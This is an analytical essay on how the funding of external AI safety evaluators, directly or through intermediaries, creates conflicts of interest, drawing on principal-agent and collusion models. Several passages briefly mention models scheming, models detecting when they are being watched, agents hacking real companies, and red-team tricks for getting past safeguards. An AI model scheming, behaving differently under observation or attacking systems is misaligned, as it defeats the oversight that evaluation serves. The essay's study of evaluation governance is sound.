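# Conflicts of interest in external AI safety evaluators paid through intermediaries

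## External evaluators and the routes by which they are paid

External AI evaluators are outside people and organisations that test a company's AI systems or assess its safety practices. The company under evaluation is the developer. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Evaluators' money for staff and computing power often reaches them through somebody other than the developer, such as a consulting group, a charitable foundation, a government agency or a shared fund. An intermediary is any party through which money, instructions or findings pass between the developer and the people who do the evaluation. The payment chain is the sequence of parties from the original source of the money to those people.

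Reformers often propose paying evaluators through an intermediary so that they don't depend on the developers they evaluate. This may work if the intermediary shields the evaluator from the developer's displeasure at a bad result. But an intermediary has interests of its own, and it can also leave the developer's influence intact while making it harder to see.

### What evaluators do

Capability tests measure what a system can do, especially anything dangerous. The evaluator typically gives the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. Many developers set thresholds in advance, such as the ability to help substantially with making a biological weapon, and a model that crosses one needs extra safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes such testing as the first of two stages in its members' risk assessments.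 For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous tasks, deception, the planning of laboratory work and offensive hacking. The outside teams used their own methods, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*.

In the second stage, the evaluator tests safeguards by acting as an attacker and trying to get the system to do what they should prevent. A tester might press a model over a long conversation until it stops refusing, or ask about a chemical in an unusual notation that the safeguards fail to recognise. The Forum reports that such testing often finds harmful capabilities still accessible, because safety training has changed the model's behaviour only superficially.

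Alignment assessments test whether a system does what people intend, including when it has an opportunity to deceive them. Apollo Research, for example, looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its overseers. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a prominent American nonprofit evaluator, extends the work to the developer's own records. Under this approach, an evaluator examines past incidents inside the company and asks whether training may have suppressed the signs of something worse.

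Reviews of company practice deal mostly with documents and reasoning. A reviewer looks for weak steps in the argument from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, such as treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence that the model is harmless. The 2026 work listed in METR's *Featured Research* includes reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and an investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Forum acknowledges that document review is limited because documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

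The purpose of an evaluation matters as much as its type. Some evaluators check a developer's claims by reviewing the developer's own tests or running different ones. Others supply expertise the developer lacks by designing tests for its internal use, which the Forum calls supplementation. An evaluator doing supplementary work is close to being extra staff, and people outside the company may never need to rely on the result. The same organisation can do supplementary work for a developer under one contract and check that developer's claims under another.

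None of these methods is as reliable as a physical measurement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that results are hard to extend beyond the specific settings of a test. He nonetheless sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being watched, which undermines tests of how they behave unwatched. Evaluators therefore have to judge what a result means, which leaves more room for a conflict of interest to influence the conclusion than a simple pass mark would.

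### How many evaluators there are

Andrew Freedman told NPR in autumn 2026 that the field had a few dozen organisations worldwide. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for laws creating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government would license to check developers against safety criteria. This is one person's estimate, and any count depends on who is included. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of research organisations in the field, had twelve members in November 2026, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Academics, government agencies, civil-society groups and large contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems.

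The specialist organisations are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. People with the right skills have often worked for a developer or alongside its staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts in such a field will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Banning evaluators with any past connection to a developer would therefore shrink an already small pool.

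### Who uses the results

Developers are usually the first to use an evaluator's findings. They test, fix and test again before deciding whether to release a model, and they often mention outside results in the "system card", the report that accompanies a release. Governments also use the results. METR's *November 2025 progress report* lists both government risk tracking and company risk management as uses of its work. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on measuring AI, expects that businesses and governments will need evaluators' help to decide how to adopt AI.

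Legislators have begun to give external evaluators' findings a formal role. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 1, 2028, and to publish summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. More people are therefore relying on findings from evaluators they had no say in hiring.

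### Principals, agents and conflicts of interest

In a house sale, the owner might pay a surveyor to inspect the house and show her report to possible buyers. The owner is the principal, and the surveyor is the agent, who acts on his behalf and should serve his wishes. She knows things he cannot easily check, such as how carefully she looked at the roof. A buyer who uses the report without paying for it is a relying party. In AI evaluation, the developer often has the owner's role, and the public, regulators and customers have the buyer's.

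Suppose the surveyor gets most of her work through one property broker, who earns a commission only when a house sells. She has a reason to keep the broker happy, and reporting a rotten roof could stop the sale. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a secondary interest could bias a professional judgement, whether or not it does.

A house surveyor who works for a broker may still report every rotten beam. Showing that she is biased would take further evidence, such as a second surveyor finding rot in houses she passed, or milder reports for this broker than for others. Similarly, an evaluator's ties to a developer do not show that its findings are wrong. But an evaluator can have a conflict of interest even if it sincerely believes it is honest.

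Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, staff describe a possible conflict in writing and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment if METR published those details. Bak-Coleman, a critic of the field, applies this test to the evaluators themselves and argues that they could fail it because of their shared donors and former colleagues. The test concerns trust, though, so an evaluator could fail it while reporting accurately.

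*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the American energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. The fees created a conflict of interest, which led to a failure of judgement when signs of fraud appeared and Andersen, according to the paper, looked away to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

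An evaluator can have conflicts of interest beyond the fee for its current job. It may depend on repeat business from one developer. Its staff may own shares in a developer, particularly if they used to work there and cannot yet sell, or they may hope to work there later. They may also have friends or a spouse at the company, and no change to how the evaluator is paid would remove those conflicts.

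### Six payment routes and four powers

Money is only one of the ways to influence an evaluation. Four powers matter for the analysis of payment chains, and different parties can hold them:

- Supplying the money, which includes the power to withhold it next time.
- Choosing the evaluator, and so preferring a lenient one or dropping a strict one.
- Granting access to the system, to internal records and to staff.
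- Seeing the draft, and so having a chance to dispute or remove a finding before relying parties learn of it.

The table shows who would ordinarily hold each power. A prime contractor (second row) is a company that holds the main contract and hires others to do part of the work.

| Route | Who supplies the money | Who chooses the evaluator | Who grants access | Who sees the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
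| Direct contract | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Consulting group or prime contractor | The developer or a government, through the group | The payer chooses the group; the group chooses the people | The developer | The group, and usually the developer |
| Donor | Foundations and individuals | Donors choose which organisations to support; the developer chooses which of them to admit | The developer, for unreleased systems | The developer, if the work is confidential |
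| Government | Taxpayers, through an agency | The agency, sometimes with the developer's consent | The developer, unless a law compels it | The agency, the developer or both |
| Pooled fund | Several payers, which may include developers | The fund's managers | The developer, perhaps under the fund's rules | Whoever the fund's rules name |
| Insurer | The insurer, out of the developer's premiums | The insurer | The developer, as a condition of cover | The insurer, and probably the developer |

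The entries generalise from a few known arrangements, and the last two rows describe how such routes would work in principle. Actual terms vary and are often not public. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency in the field was "quite poor overall right now".

A developer that contracts directly with an evaluator can hold all four powers, so this route attracts the most suspicion. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has pointed out that evaluators described as independent sign contracts with the companies they assess (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues explain in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluator that needs continuous demand from developers has an incentive to produce favourable assessments to keep its customers. A consulting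 group adds a layer between the developer and the individual evaluator, but the developer may still choose and pay the group.

Donor funding means the developer no longer controls the evaluator's funding, but the developer still controls access to the model. METR, for instance, is funded mainly by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, yet it uses access and free tokens (the units in which developers meter the use of a model) that those companies provide. The developer can also keep control over publication. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records OpenAI's terms at the time. Evaluators could publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model. Work done before release fell under a non-disclosure agreement, so evaluators needed the company's approval to publish, and the company could redact what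 they wrote.

Governments can also control some parts of an evaluation without controlling the others. Thurnherr and colleagues describe agencies that write tests themselves, write them jointly with hired experts, or give grants to outsiders who work alone. The grants encourage new organisations and experimental methods, but the agency may know too little about the work to control its quality. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* describes an arrangement between the company and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, in which the government would create the tests and Scale would run them. Developers could choose whether to share the results with the institute, so the government might not learn how a model did on a test it had designed.

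Pooled funds and insurers both have a precedent in steam boiler inspection. After a fatal explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now certify vehicles and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie recommend this model as a guide for AI. Pooling prevents any single owner from cutting off the inspector's funding, and insurance gives the inspector's employer its own reason to find defects, because it must pay for the damage if a boiler explodes.

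### Embedded evaluation and the question of funding in autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside the developer with access meant to resemble an employee's. Earlier evaluators mostly tested a model from outside for a short period. An evaluator inside could also see how the company handles warnings and uses its most capable models before release. Bak-Coleman traces the idea to the resident inspectors at nuclear power stations. In the United States, those inspectors work for the nuclear regulator, whereas the first embedded AI evaluators come from the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic pays for them. Embedding can therefore give evaluators much more access while the developer still controls the money and chooses the evaluator.

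Before summer 2026, mainly specialists worried about how evaluators were funded. Then AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked the systems of real businesses and governments. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly backed the idea. The federal government left the matter to voluntary commitments, including an accord that leading developers signed at the White House on September 29. Evaluators now had a public role but no public budget, and CNBC reported that nobody had settled how to fund them, what access they would get or whom they would report to.

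*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regarded the established safety groups as too close to the leading developers. The developers' defenders replied that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judge what models can do. The criticism and the reply may both be correct.

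Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem goes beyond who pays for a given report, because an auditor who publishes an unfavourable one must also ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Freedman fears that evaluators who depend on developers for revenue will start to approve whatever they see. Anthropic conceded that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". It said that it would fund Accenture's work directly because of its urgency, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

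## How an evaluator comes to answer to several parties

If a government or a pooled fund took over an evaluator's funding, the developer would still decide what the evaluator could see. The evaluator would then have to satisfy its new funder and would still need the developer's goodwill. Economists call this situation, in which several principals who usually want different things try to influence the same agent, common agency.

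*Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) describes two ways in which one agent comes to answer to several parties. Sometimes the parties choose to hand a decision to the same agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through the same broker. In other cases the agent already has the power to decide, and the people affected try to influence it. An AI evaluator can be in both positions. A developer and a consulting group may have jointly hired it, while the public is affected by a report it didn't commission.

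### Bidding for a report

The simplest model treats the principals as bidders. It comes from a second paper of the same year, Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*. Applied to evaluation, it runs as follows. The evaluator can write any of several reports. Each principal i offers a reward tᵢ(x) for report x. Writing x costs the evaluator c(x), which may include the discomfort of misleading people. The evaluator looks at all the offers and picks the report that maximises

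t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + tₙ(x) − c(x).

The rewards need not be cash. The paper's examples include professors who use threats or favours to get ahead in a secretary's queue, and a regulator who retires and takes a lucrative job in the industry. For an AI evaluator, the reward could be a renewed contract or early access to the next model.

In an equilibrium, no bidder wants to change its offers given what the others offer. The paper calls an equilibrium truthful if the differences between a bidder's offers match the differences in what the reports are worth to it. The main result is that in a truthful equilibrium, the agent always picks the action with the largest total payoff for the bidders and itself. Other equilibria can be worse. In one example, two bidders could each buy the half of an object they prefer, for a combined value of 12, but both bid only for the whole and one of them gets it,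 for a value of 8. Bernheim and Whinston expect truthful outcomes to prevail where bidders can talk to each other beforehand, because only those outcomes survive such talks.

A hypothetical example shows what can happen when the public makes no offer. A developer would gain $0.5 million from a mild report. Its insurer would gain $0.3 million from a severe one, because it could then charge a premium that matched the risk. The evaluator would give up $0.1 million to avoid writing the mild report. The developer wins by offering $0.4 million, just enough to match the insurer's best offer and overcome the evaluator's reluctance. Suppose the severe report is also worth $5 million to the public. If the public makes no offer, its term in the sum is zero for every report, and the evaluator still writes the mild one. This outcome is efficient in the model, because the total covers only those who take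 part. If the public could bid, it and the insurer would need to offer only $0.4 million between them to get the severe report.

The paper also allows some principals to reward the agent at lower cost than others. Each principal's interests are then weighted by how effectively it can pay, and Bernheim and Whinston conclude that principals with lower costs will have more influence. A public with no means of paying therefore has a weight of zero. A developer's weight may be very high, because opening a model to an evaluator costs the developer little and may be worth a great deal to the evaluator.

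The agent can also profit when its principals disagree. Without the insurer, the developer in the invented case would pay only $0.1 million, just enough to offset the evaluator's reluctance. When the insurer bids against the developer, the evaluator has a net gain of $0.3 million. *Common Agency and Coordination*, which extends the theory to lobbying, finds that competition between lobbies can let the government capture all the gain available to the parties.

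In the model, the principals' offers are enforceable payment schedules, as Martimort and Stole point out in a later treatment, but a developer can hardly sign a contract that pays more for a mild report. It can only let the evaluator expect further work. The model therefore leaves out an important feature of evaluation, which is that the evaluator has to guess how much work it would lose by writing a severe report. The evaluator may soften a finding to avoid a punishment that the developer never intended.

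### When the principals cannot see the work

In the bidding model, the principals know which action the agent took. *Common Agency* drops that assumption. The principals see only an outcome, which depends on both the agent's hidden action and luck, so they have to tie their rewards to the outcome. This is closer to safety testing, where a clean report could mean that the model is safe or that the evaluator barely tested it.

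The main result has two parts. First, whatever action the agent takes, the principals' combined rewards bring it about at the lowest possible total cost. An arrangement that wasted money would not last, because any principal could cancel out the others' offers and substitute its own. Second, the agent generally takes the action the principals would have chosen together only if, by cooperating, they could have done as well as if they could watch the agent. That condition holds, for instance, when the agent does not mind risk, but a small evaluator that depends on a few contracts probably does.

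When the condition fails, the usual problem is too little effort. Suppose three funders would each gain $100,000 from more careful testing, and that inducing it would cost $150,000 in extra rewards. The testing is worth paying for because the funders would gain $300,000 in total. But each funder compares its own $100,000 gain with the full $150,000 cost, so none of them pays. Bernheim and Whinston prove a version of this for cases in which higher effort requires steeper rewards, which expose the agent to more risk. An evaluator with several funders can therefore be careless even though none of them wants a false report.

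As a remedy, the paper proposes that the principals make their offers to a neutral intermediary, which then makes a single offer to the agent. This gives the same result as cooperation would have, but only if the principals cannot deal with the agent directly. A developer that supplies the model and answers the evaluator's questions deals with the evaluator directly, so this condition is not met.

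### Paying for what can be counted

Evaluators also have several tasks, some much easier to observe than others. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies contracts for this kind of work. In its model, an agent divides its effort among tasks, and the burden on the agent depends on its total effort. The principal sees noisy measures of some tasks and can pay a fixed sum plus a bonus based on those measures.

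Suppose an evaluator splits its time between running standard tests and looking for failures that nobody has listed. It earns a bonus for every standard test but nothing extra for the search, because the client cannot tell how hard it searched. If an hour of either takes the same effort, an evaluator that cared only about money would stop searching altogether. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate the problem with schools, where critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

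A fixed wage can be the best contract when some of the work is hard to measure, even if the principal can measure the rest well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be on the others. For an evaluator, this favours a fixed fee that does not vary with the number of tests or the result, provided the evaluator is willing to do decent work without a bonus. A fixed fee does not remove the incentive to win renewal, however, and a client deciding whether to rehire the evaluator will judge it on what the client can see, such as punctuality, ease of cooperation and whether the findings were welcome.

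In the same model, limits on outside work should be tightest where performance is hardest to measure, because an employer can't direct such a worker with bonuses and has to remove competing attractions instead. This is an argument against letting evaluators sell other services to the developers they assess. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) observes that even when a public body appoints the evaluator, a conflict of interest can persist if the company under audit also buys non-audit services from that evaluator. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. One organisation could run standard tests for a fee per test, while another investigated freely on a fixed budget.

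*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) describes a related problem among AI companies. In its model, companies settle into "proxy compliance" when visible signs of responsibility take fewer resources than reducing the harm, and enforcement depends on evidence that others can verify. Independent access to a company's internal systems can shift it towards real improvement. This supports giving evaluators more access, but an evaluator's report is also a visible sign of responsibility, and a developer may value it mainly for that reason.

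### When several principals become a problem

An agent can often serve several principals without trouble. A surveyor who inspects a roof for a couple who own the house together has two principals but no split loyalty, because both want to know the roof's condition. Judging from the models, six conditions make split loyalty likely and hard to correct.

Answering to several parties creates a conflict only if they want different reports. A developer under pressure to release a model may prefer a mild report, and a consulting group may prefer one that offends no future client. An insurer has more reason to want an accurate one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls insurers natural principals for auditors because they profit from measuring risk correctly.

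A softened report can go undetected for long only if customers can't easily check its quality by repeating the tests. Checking is particularly hard in AI because there is often no agreed standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification, and more than half named no explicit auditor role. About two-thirds of the audits were concepts or proposals, though, so these figures describe a young research literature better than commercial practice.

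The people who can reward or punish the evaluator have to be different from the people who rely on it. This can do harm even when no one pressures the evaluator. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models an insurer that could audit the firms it covers. The insurer buys too little auditing because it does not benefit when others use the audit as a certificate. A donor or developer that pays for safety tests may buy too few for the same reason.

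Evaluators depend on a few clients for future work. An evaluator with three similar clients loses a third of its income if one leaves, compared with 2.5% for an evaluator with 40.

Answering to several parties becomes a problem only when the evaluator's duties conflict and no rule ranks them. For example, an evaluator may owe the developer confidentiality and also feel bound to warn the public. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the observation that agency law focuses on an agent's duty to a given principal and deals less with conflicts among several principals. One legal remedy is to get every principal's consent. The paper considers this highly impractical for an AI agent with thousands or millions of users, and the public that relies on a safety report is at least as large. A contract can rank the duties, for instance by stating that a duty to report a serious danger overrides confidentiality.

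Finally, readers have to be unable to see the payment chain, because a reader who knows that the developer paid can treat a favourable report with caution. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, want auditors to map who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party. They grade an auditor's independence from its principals on a scale from 0 to 3. An auditor that reviews its own work gets 0, and a separate organisation that takes the audited company's money gets 2. To get 3, an auditor must be appointed and paid by a third party and have enforceable access. Taken literally, the scale could give a 3 to an evaluator whose money came from developers through a pooled fund, because it covers only the last payer.

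Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how much this kind of independence might matter. In their model, an internal team reports 60% of the faults it catches, an external firm paid by the company reports 90%, and an auditor with the top grade reports all of them. An internal team that uses different AI tools from the audited system and protects its records well finds and reports 51.6% of the faults it is worst at finding. For an external firm that uses the audited system's own model family, the figure is 8.9%, because the firm tends to miss what that system missed. Shared technical blind spots could therefore matter more than who pays. But they chose the reporting rates rather than measuring them, and those rates let payment do so little damage that other factors naturally look more important.

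### When softening a finding pays

The conditions can be put into a single comparison. Suppose an evaluator has found something serious and must decide whether to report it plainly or soften it. Let q be the added chance that a plain report will lose it future work worth V. Let d be the chance that a softened report will later come to light, at a cost of R. Let h be the value that the evaluator places on candour for its own sake. It softens the finding if

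qV > dR + h.

The left side is what the evaluator expects to lose by being candid, and the right side is what it expects to lose by softening its findings. V includes anything the evaluator would miss, so a donor-funded organisation that takes no fees can still have a large V if it needs the developer's models for its research. Several of the conditions above affect these terms. Dependence on few clients raises V, costly checking lowers d, and R is small when the people who rely on the report cannot punish the evaluator.

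In an illustrative case with q = 0.30, V = $2 million, d = 0.10, R = $3 million and h = $0.1 million, candour costs the evaluator an expected $0.6 million and softening costs an expected $0.4 million, so the evaluator softens its findings. Suppose a second principal then re-tests a sample of those findings, as has been done in other industries. If the re-tests raise d to 0.25, the expected cost of softening rises to $0.85 million and the evaluator reports candidly. Adding a principal therefore does not necessarily make an evaluator less honest.

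The result depends on what the second principal wants. Suppose it is a consulting group that re-tests findings but also fears losing its own contracts with the developer. The group might then drop an evaluator that causes trouble, which would raise q to 0.50. The table compares this case with the others and adds one in which the evaluator simply has less to lose.

| Invented case | Expected cost of candour (qV) | Expected cost of softening (dR + h) | Evaluator's choice |
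|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | $0.60m | $0.40m | Softens |
| Second principal re-tests (d = 0.25) | $0.60m | $0.85m | Reports |
| Second principal re-tests but also punishes bad news (d = 0.25, q = 0.50) | $1.00m | $0.85m | Softens |
| No re-test, but less work at stake (V = $1.2m) | $0.36m | $0.40m | Reports |

With the starting values, the evaluator reports only if d is above about 17%. A re-test may not be enough if it is rare or if the developer can persuade the second principal to keep quiet about it.

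A government could also change the rewards. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to compare two ways of paying private regulators of AI companies. A bounty rewards a regulator for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" pays every regulator in advance, and the government takes the money back if it later discovers wrongdoing at a company the regulator oversees. In the example above, any bounty over $0.2 million would make the evaluator report. A vigilant incentive would have to exceed $2 million, because at d = 0.10 the evaluator expects to lose only a tenth of it.

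That makes bounties look cheap, but they have drawbacks that the inequality leaves out. An evaluator who could earn a bounty has a reason to exaggerate. In the paper's model, only unsafe companies generate bounties, so a regulator that made the industry safe would lose its income. Vigilant incentives avoid this problem, but they require another institution to keep monitoring the companies after the evaluator has finished.

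The inequality treats softening as a deliberate calculation, but an evaluator may not experience it as one. Test results need interpretation, and an evaluator who hopes for another contract may sincerely come to favour the milder reading. In that case h offers little protection, because the evaluator does not think it is being less candid.

### Whether reputation is enough

If the chance of exposure, d, is low enough, a small evaluator's reputation can't be worth enough to keep it honest, because the evaluator can't lose more than its whole business. Many people in the credit-rating industry argued that payment by the rated companies was harmless, because an agency whose ratings nobody trusted would soon have nothing to sell. AI evaluators could make the same argument, but it holds only if R is so large that dR + h exceeds qV even when exposure is unlikely. With the starting values above,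 R would have to be more than $5 million, or more than $25 million if the chance of exposure were 2%.

The argument still has serious theoretical support. In *Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley show that reputation can keep credit ratings sound in equilibrium even when debt issuers pay for them. They find that a distortion remains because the buyer of a rating need not reveal it. AI developers can likewise withhold an evaluation's result if the contract allows it. The published reports could then make the industry look safer than it is, even if each one is accurate.

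*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026), an example closer to AI evaluation, proposes that several auditors vote on whether a "skill", an add-on package for a language model, is safe. Auditors who vote with the losing side would forfeit part of a deposit and lose reputation. In a simulation of 20 auditors, five of them malicious, over 600 rounds, the reputation scores of consistently honest auditors rose from 100 to about 745, while those of the malicious auditors fell below 12.

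The scheme works because most of the auditors are honest, so the majority verdict is correct. If most of them softened their findings, the same rule would punish the few who did not. The scheme also needs several auditors to judge the same item, but developers decide how many evaluators see an unreleased model. Extra evaluators may also add less than their number suggests, because evaluators that all use AI judges to grade their tests could make many of the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

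After the subprime mortgage crisis, *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examined the rating agencies' reply to accusations of laxity, which was that lax ratings would be too dangerous for their reputations. The paper used a formal model to show that this defence holds only under limited conditions, and called for a new business model for the agencies. Reputation is likely to restrain an agency least when it rates new products, where it has no record of good ratings to lose. AI evaluators are nearly always in this position, because the systems and the tests change every few months.

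Reputation may also be irrelevant to some of the ways fees distort results. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI developers, funders, customers and a regulator, with an evaluator that published benchmark scores. In one version, the evaluator charged developers for each submission and gave paying developers early information about new tests. Developers could submit several times and keep their best score, which raises scores through luck alone. In both runs where language models made the organisations' decisions, the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction widened slightly compared with a version without the fees. Two runs can only suggest a direction, and the simulation doesn't include evaluators' reputations. But the simulated evaluator never falsified a score, so nobody could have exposed it for lying.

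An evaluator also has a reputation with more than one audience. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* argues that, even without a conflict of interest, a rating agency's concern for its reputation is different from a concern for reliable ratings. An evaluator may look incompetent if it reports results that contradict what everyone expects, particularly if the danger it found takes years to appear. Developers may remember an evaluator as rigorous or as difficult to work with. If they choose who gets the next contract, their opinion may affect the evaluator's income sooner than the public's does.

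## When an intermediary blocks pressure and when it passes it on

An intermediary that awards the next contract may protect an evaluator from the developer's displeasure. The bidding model can't be used to test this, because every principal in it deals with the evaluator directly. The test requires a model in which an intermediary stands between the developer and the evaluator and decides what pressure to pass on.

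### Paying a supervisor to stay quiet

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) built a model with three tiers. An agent does the work, a supervisor observes the agent, and a principal relies on the supervisor's report. In one of his examples, the agent is a worker who makes parts, some of them faulty. The supervisor is an engineer who tests a sample and tells the factory's owner how many faults she found. The owner sees only that the parts have arrived.

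If the owner can see every payment among the three, he can get the truth cheaply. He pays the engineer a fixed wage whatever she reports, so she has no reason to lie, and he pays the worker less when the engineer finds many faults.

Now suppose the worker can pay the engineer in secret. A bad report would cost him part of his wage, and she loses nothing by hiding it, so both gain if he gives her a share of what he saves. In this extreme example, the owner learns nothing however much he pays the engineer, so he may as well not hire one. The owner does better if he later sees something related to the quality of the parts, such as customers' complaints, because he can tie her pay to that. Tirole gets the same result for a contractor who signs the main contract first and then hires a subcontractor on whatever terms he likes. The contractor and subcontractor do best by reporting few faults and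 splitting the payment.

Secret payments are rarely that easy to make. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) allows for this by assuming that a bribe of b is worth only λb to the certifier, where λ is at most 1. Strausz treats the extra business that Andersen allegedly got from Enron as an inefficient bribe, with λ below 1. His opposite extreme is Sony Pictures, which invented favourable reviews of its own films, so nothing was lost between giver and taker and λ was 1.

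Combining this discount with Tirole's hierarchy shows when a supervisor has no reason to accept a side payment, which is any benefit outside the contract, such as future work or access, that rewards a favourable finding. Let k be the share of a side payment's value that reaches the supervisor, and let D be what the agent stands to lose from a bad report. The agent will spend at most D to keep the supervisor quiet, so the side payment is worth at most kD to her. If reporting earns her at least kD, she has no reason to accept.

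In AI evaluation, the public corresponds to the owner, the evaluator to the engineer and the developer to the worker. The developer was a principal in the bidding model, but here it is the agent because the evaluator watches it on the public's behalf. The fit is imperfect because Tirole's owner pays the engineer and sets her terms, while the public usually does neither. The reward for reporting therefore has to come from somewhere else, perhaps a bounty or more work from a funder that values evaluators who find problems. The rule also assumes that an evaluator can hide evidence but can't make it up, so it doesn't account for the temptation to exaggerate that a bounty creates.

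### Adding an intermediary

Suppose a finding would cost a developer $40 million if it came out, perhaps by delaying a release. The values of k in the table are illustrative.

| Arrangement | k | Reward for reporting needed to prevent silence |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deals with the evaluator directly | 0.02 | $800,000 |
| A fund assigns the evaluator | 0.002 | $80,000 |
| A firm that also sells to the developer hires the evaluator | 0.03 | $1,200,000 |

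A developer that deals directly with an evaluator can hint at further contracts. These are worth much less to the evaluator than their face value, because it may not get them and would have to do the work to earn the money. If a fund assigns the evaluators, the hint is worthless. The developer could still offer a job to one of the evaluator's staff, but that is a clumsy way to buy silence, and a much smaller reward is enough to counter it.

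The firm in the last row is worse than no intermediary. The developer can place a large order with it for something unrelated to evaluation, which nobody would find odd. The firm can then return the favour by giving more work to an evaluator that keeps quiet.

The fund's protection also depends on how much is at stake. If the finding would cost the developer $400 million, the evaluator behind the fund needs a reward of $800,000, the same as an evaluator in direct contact needed when the stake was $40 million. k may not be fixed either. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) links the cost of making side payments to the parties' attitudes to risk and concludes that it varies with the stake. A developer might bother to find a discreet way of paying for a very large favour but not for a small one.

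The $80,000 protects only the evaluator. If the fund's manager can edit the report, the developer can approach him instead, and he has his own k. If he hopes to work for the developer one day, his k might be 0.01, and he would need a reward of $400,000 to leave the finding in. Each extra layer that can edit the report gives the developer another person to approach. An intermediary that hands out money and assignments but can't change the report avoids this problem.

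An intermediary may also make k look lower than it is. Sony credited its invented reviews to a real newspaper, and Strausz suggests it did so to convince filmgoers that λ was low. Sony was fined $325,000 for this false attribution rather than for praising its own films. A developer that sends its fee through a friendly firm could gain some of the same credibility, even if the evaluation is real.

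### What raises and lowers k

Future work is probably the easiest reward to disguise, so it matters a lot who selects the evaluator. If the developer chooses, or the intermediary chooses from a developer-approved list, an evaluator can earn the next job by writing a mild report, without anyone mentioning it. Drawing the evaluator by lot would prevent the report from influencing who gets the next job.

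Pressure from developers can return when evaluators' contracts come up for renewal. A fund might assign evaluators itself but ask each developer afterwards whether it was satisfied, and strict evaluators would tend to score badly. Long relationships add to the danger, because people who expect to keep dealing with each other can trade favours without a written agreement. Tirole thinks this helps to explain why organisations hire consulting firms and why governments move civil servants between posts. But rotating the evaluators would achieve less if the same fund manager dealt with the same developer for ten years.

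A developer that negotiates the fee for each job with an evaluator can hide a reward in a generous price. It can't do this if the intermediary sets the fee before testing starts. However, an intermediary that keeps a percentage of what the developer spends may still have a reason to please the developer.

A developer has more ways to pay an intermediary if the two do other business together. The danger is greater when the intermediary has few clients. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) cite a US regulator's sample of securities backed by subprime mortgages, in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals that rating agencies were paid to rate. An intermediary that served only the leading AI developers would also depend on a small number of clients.

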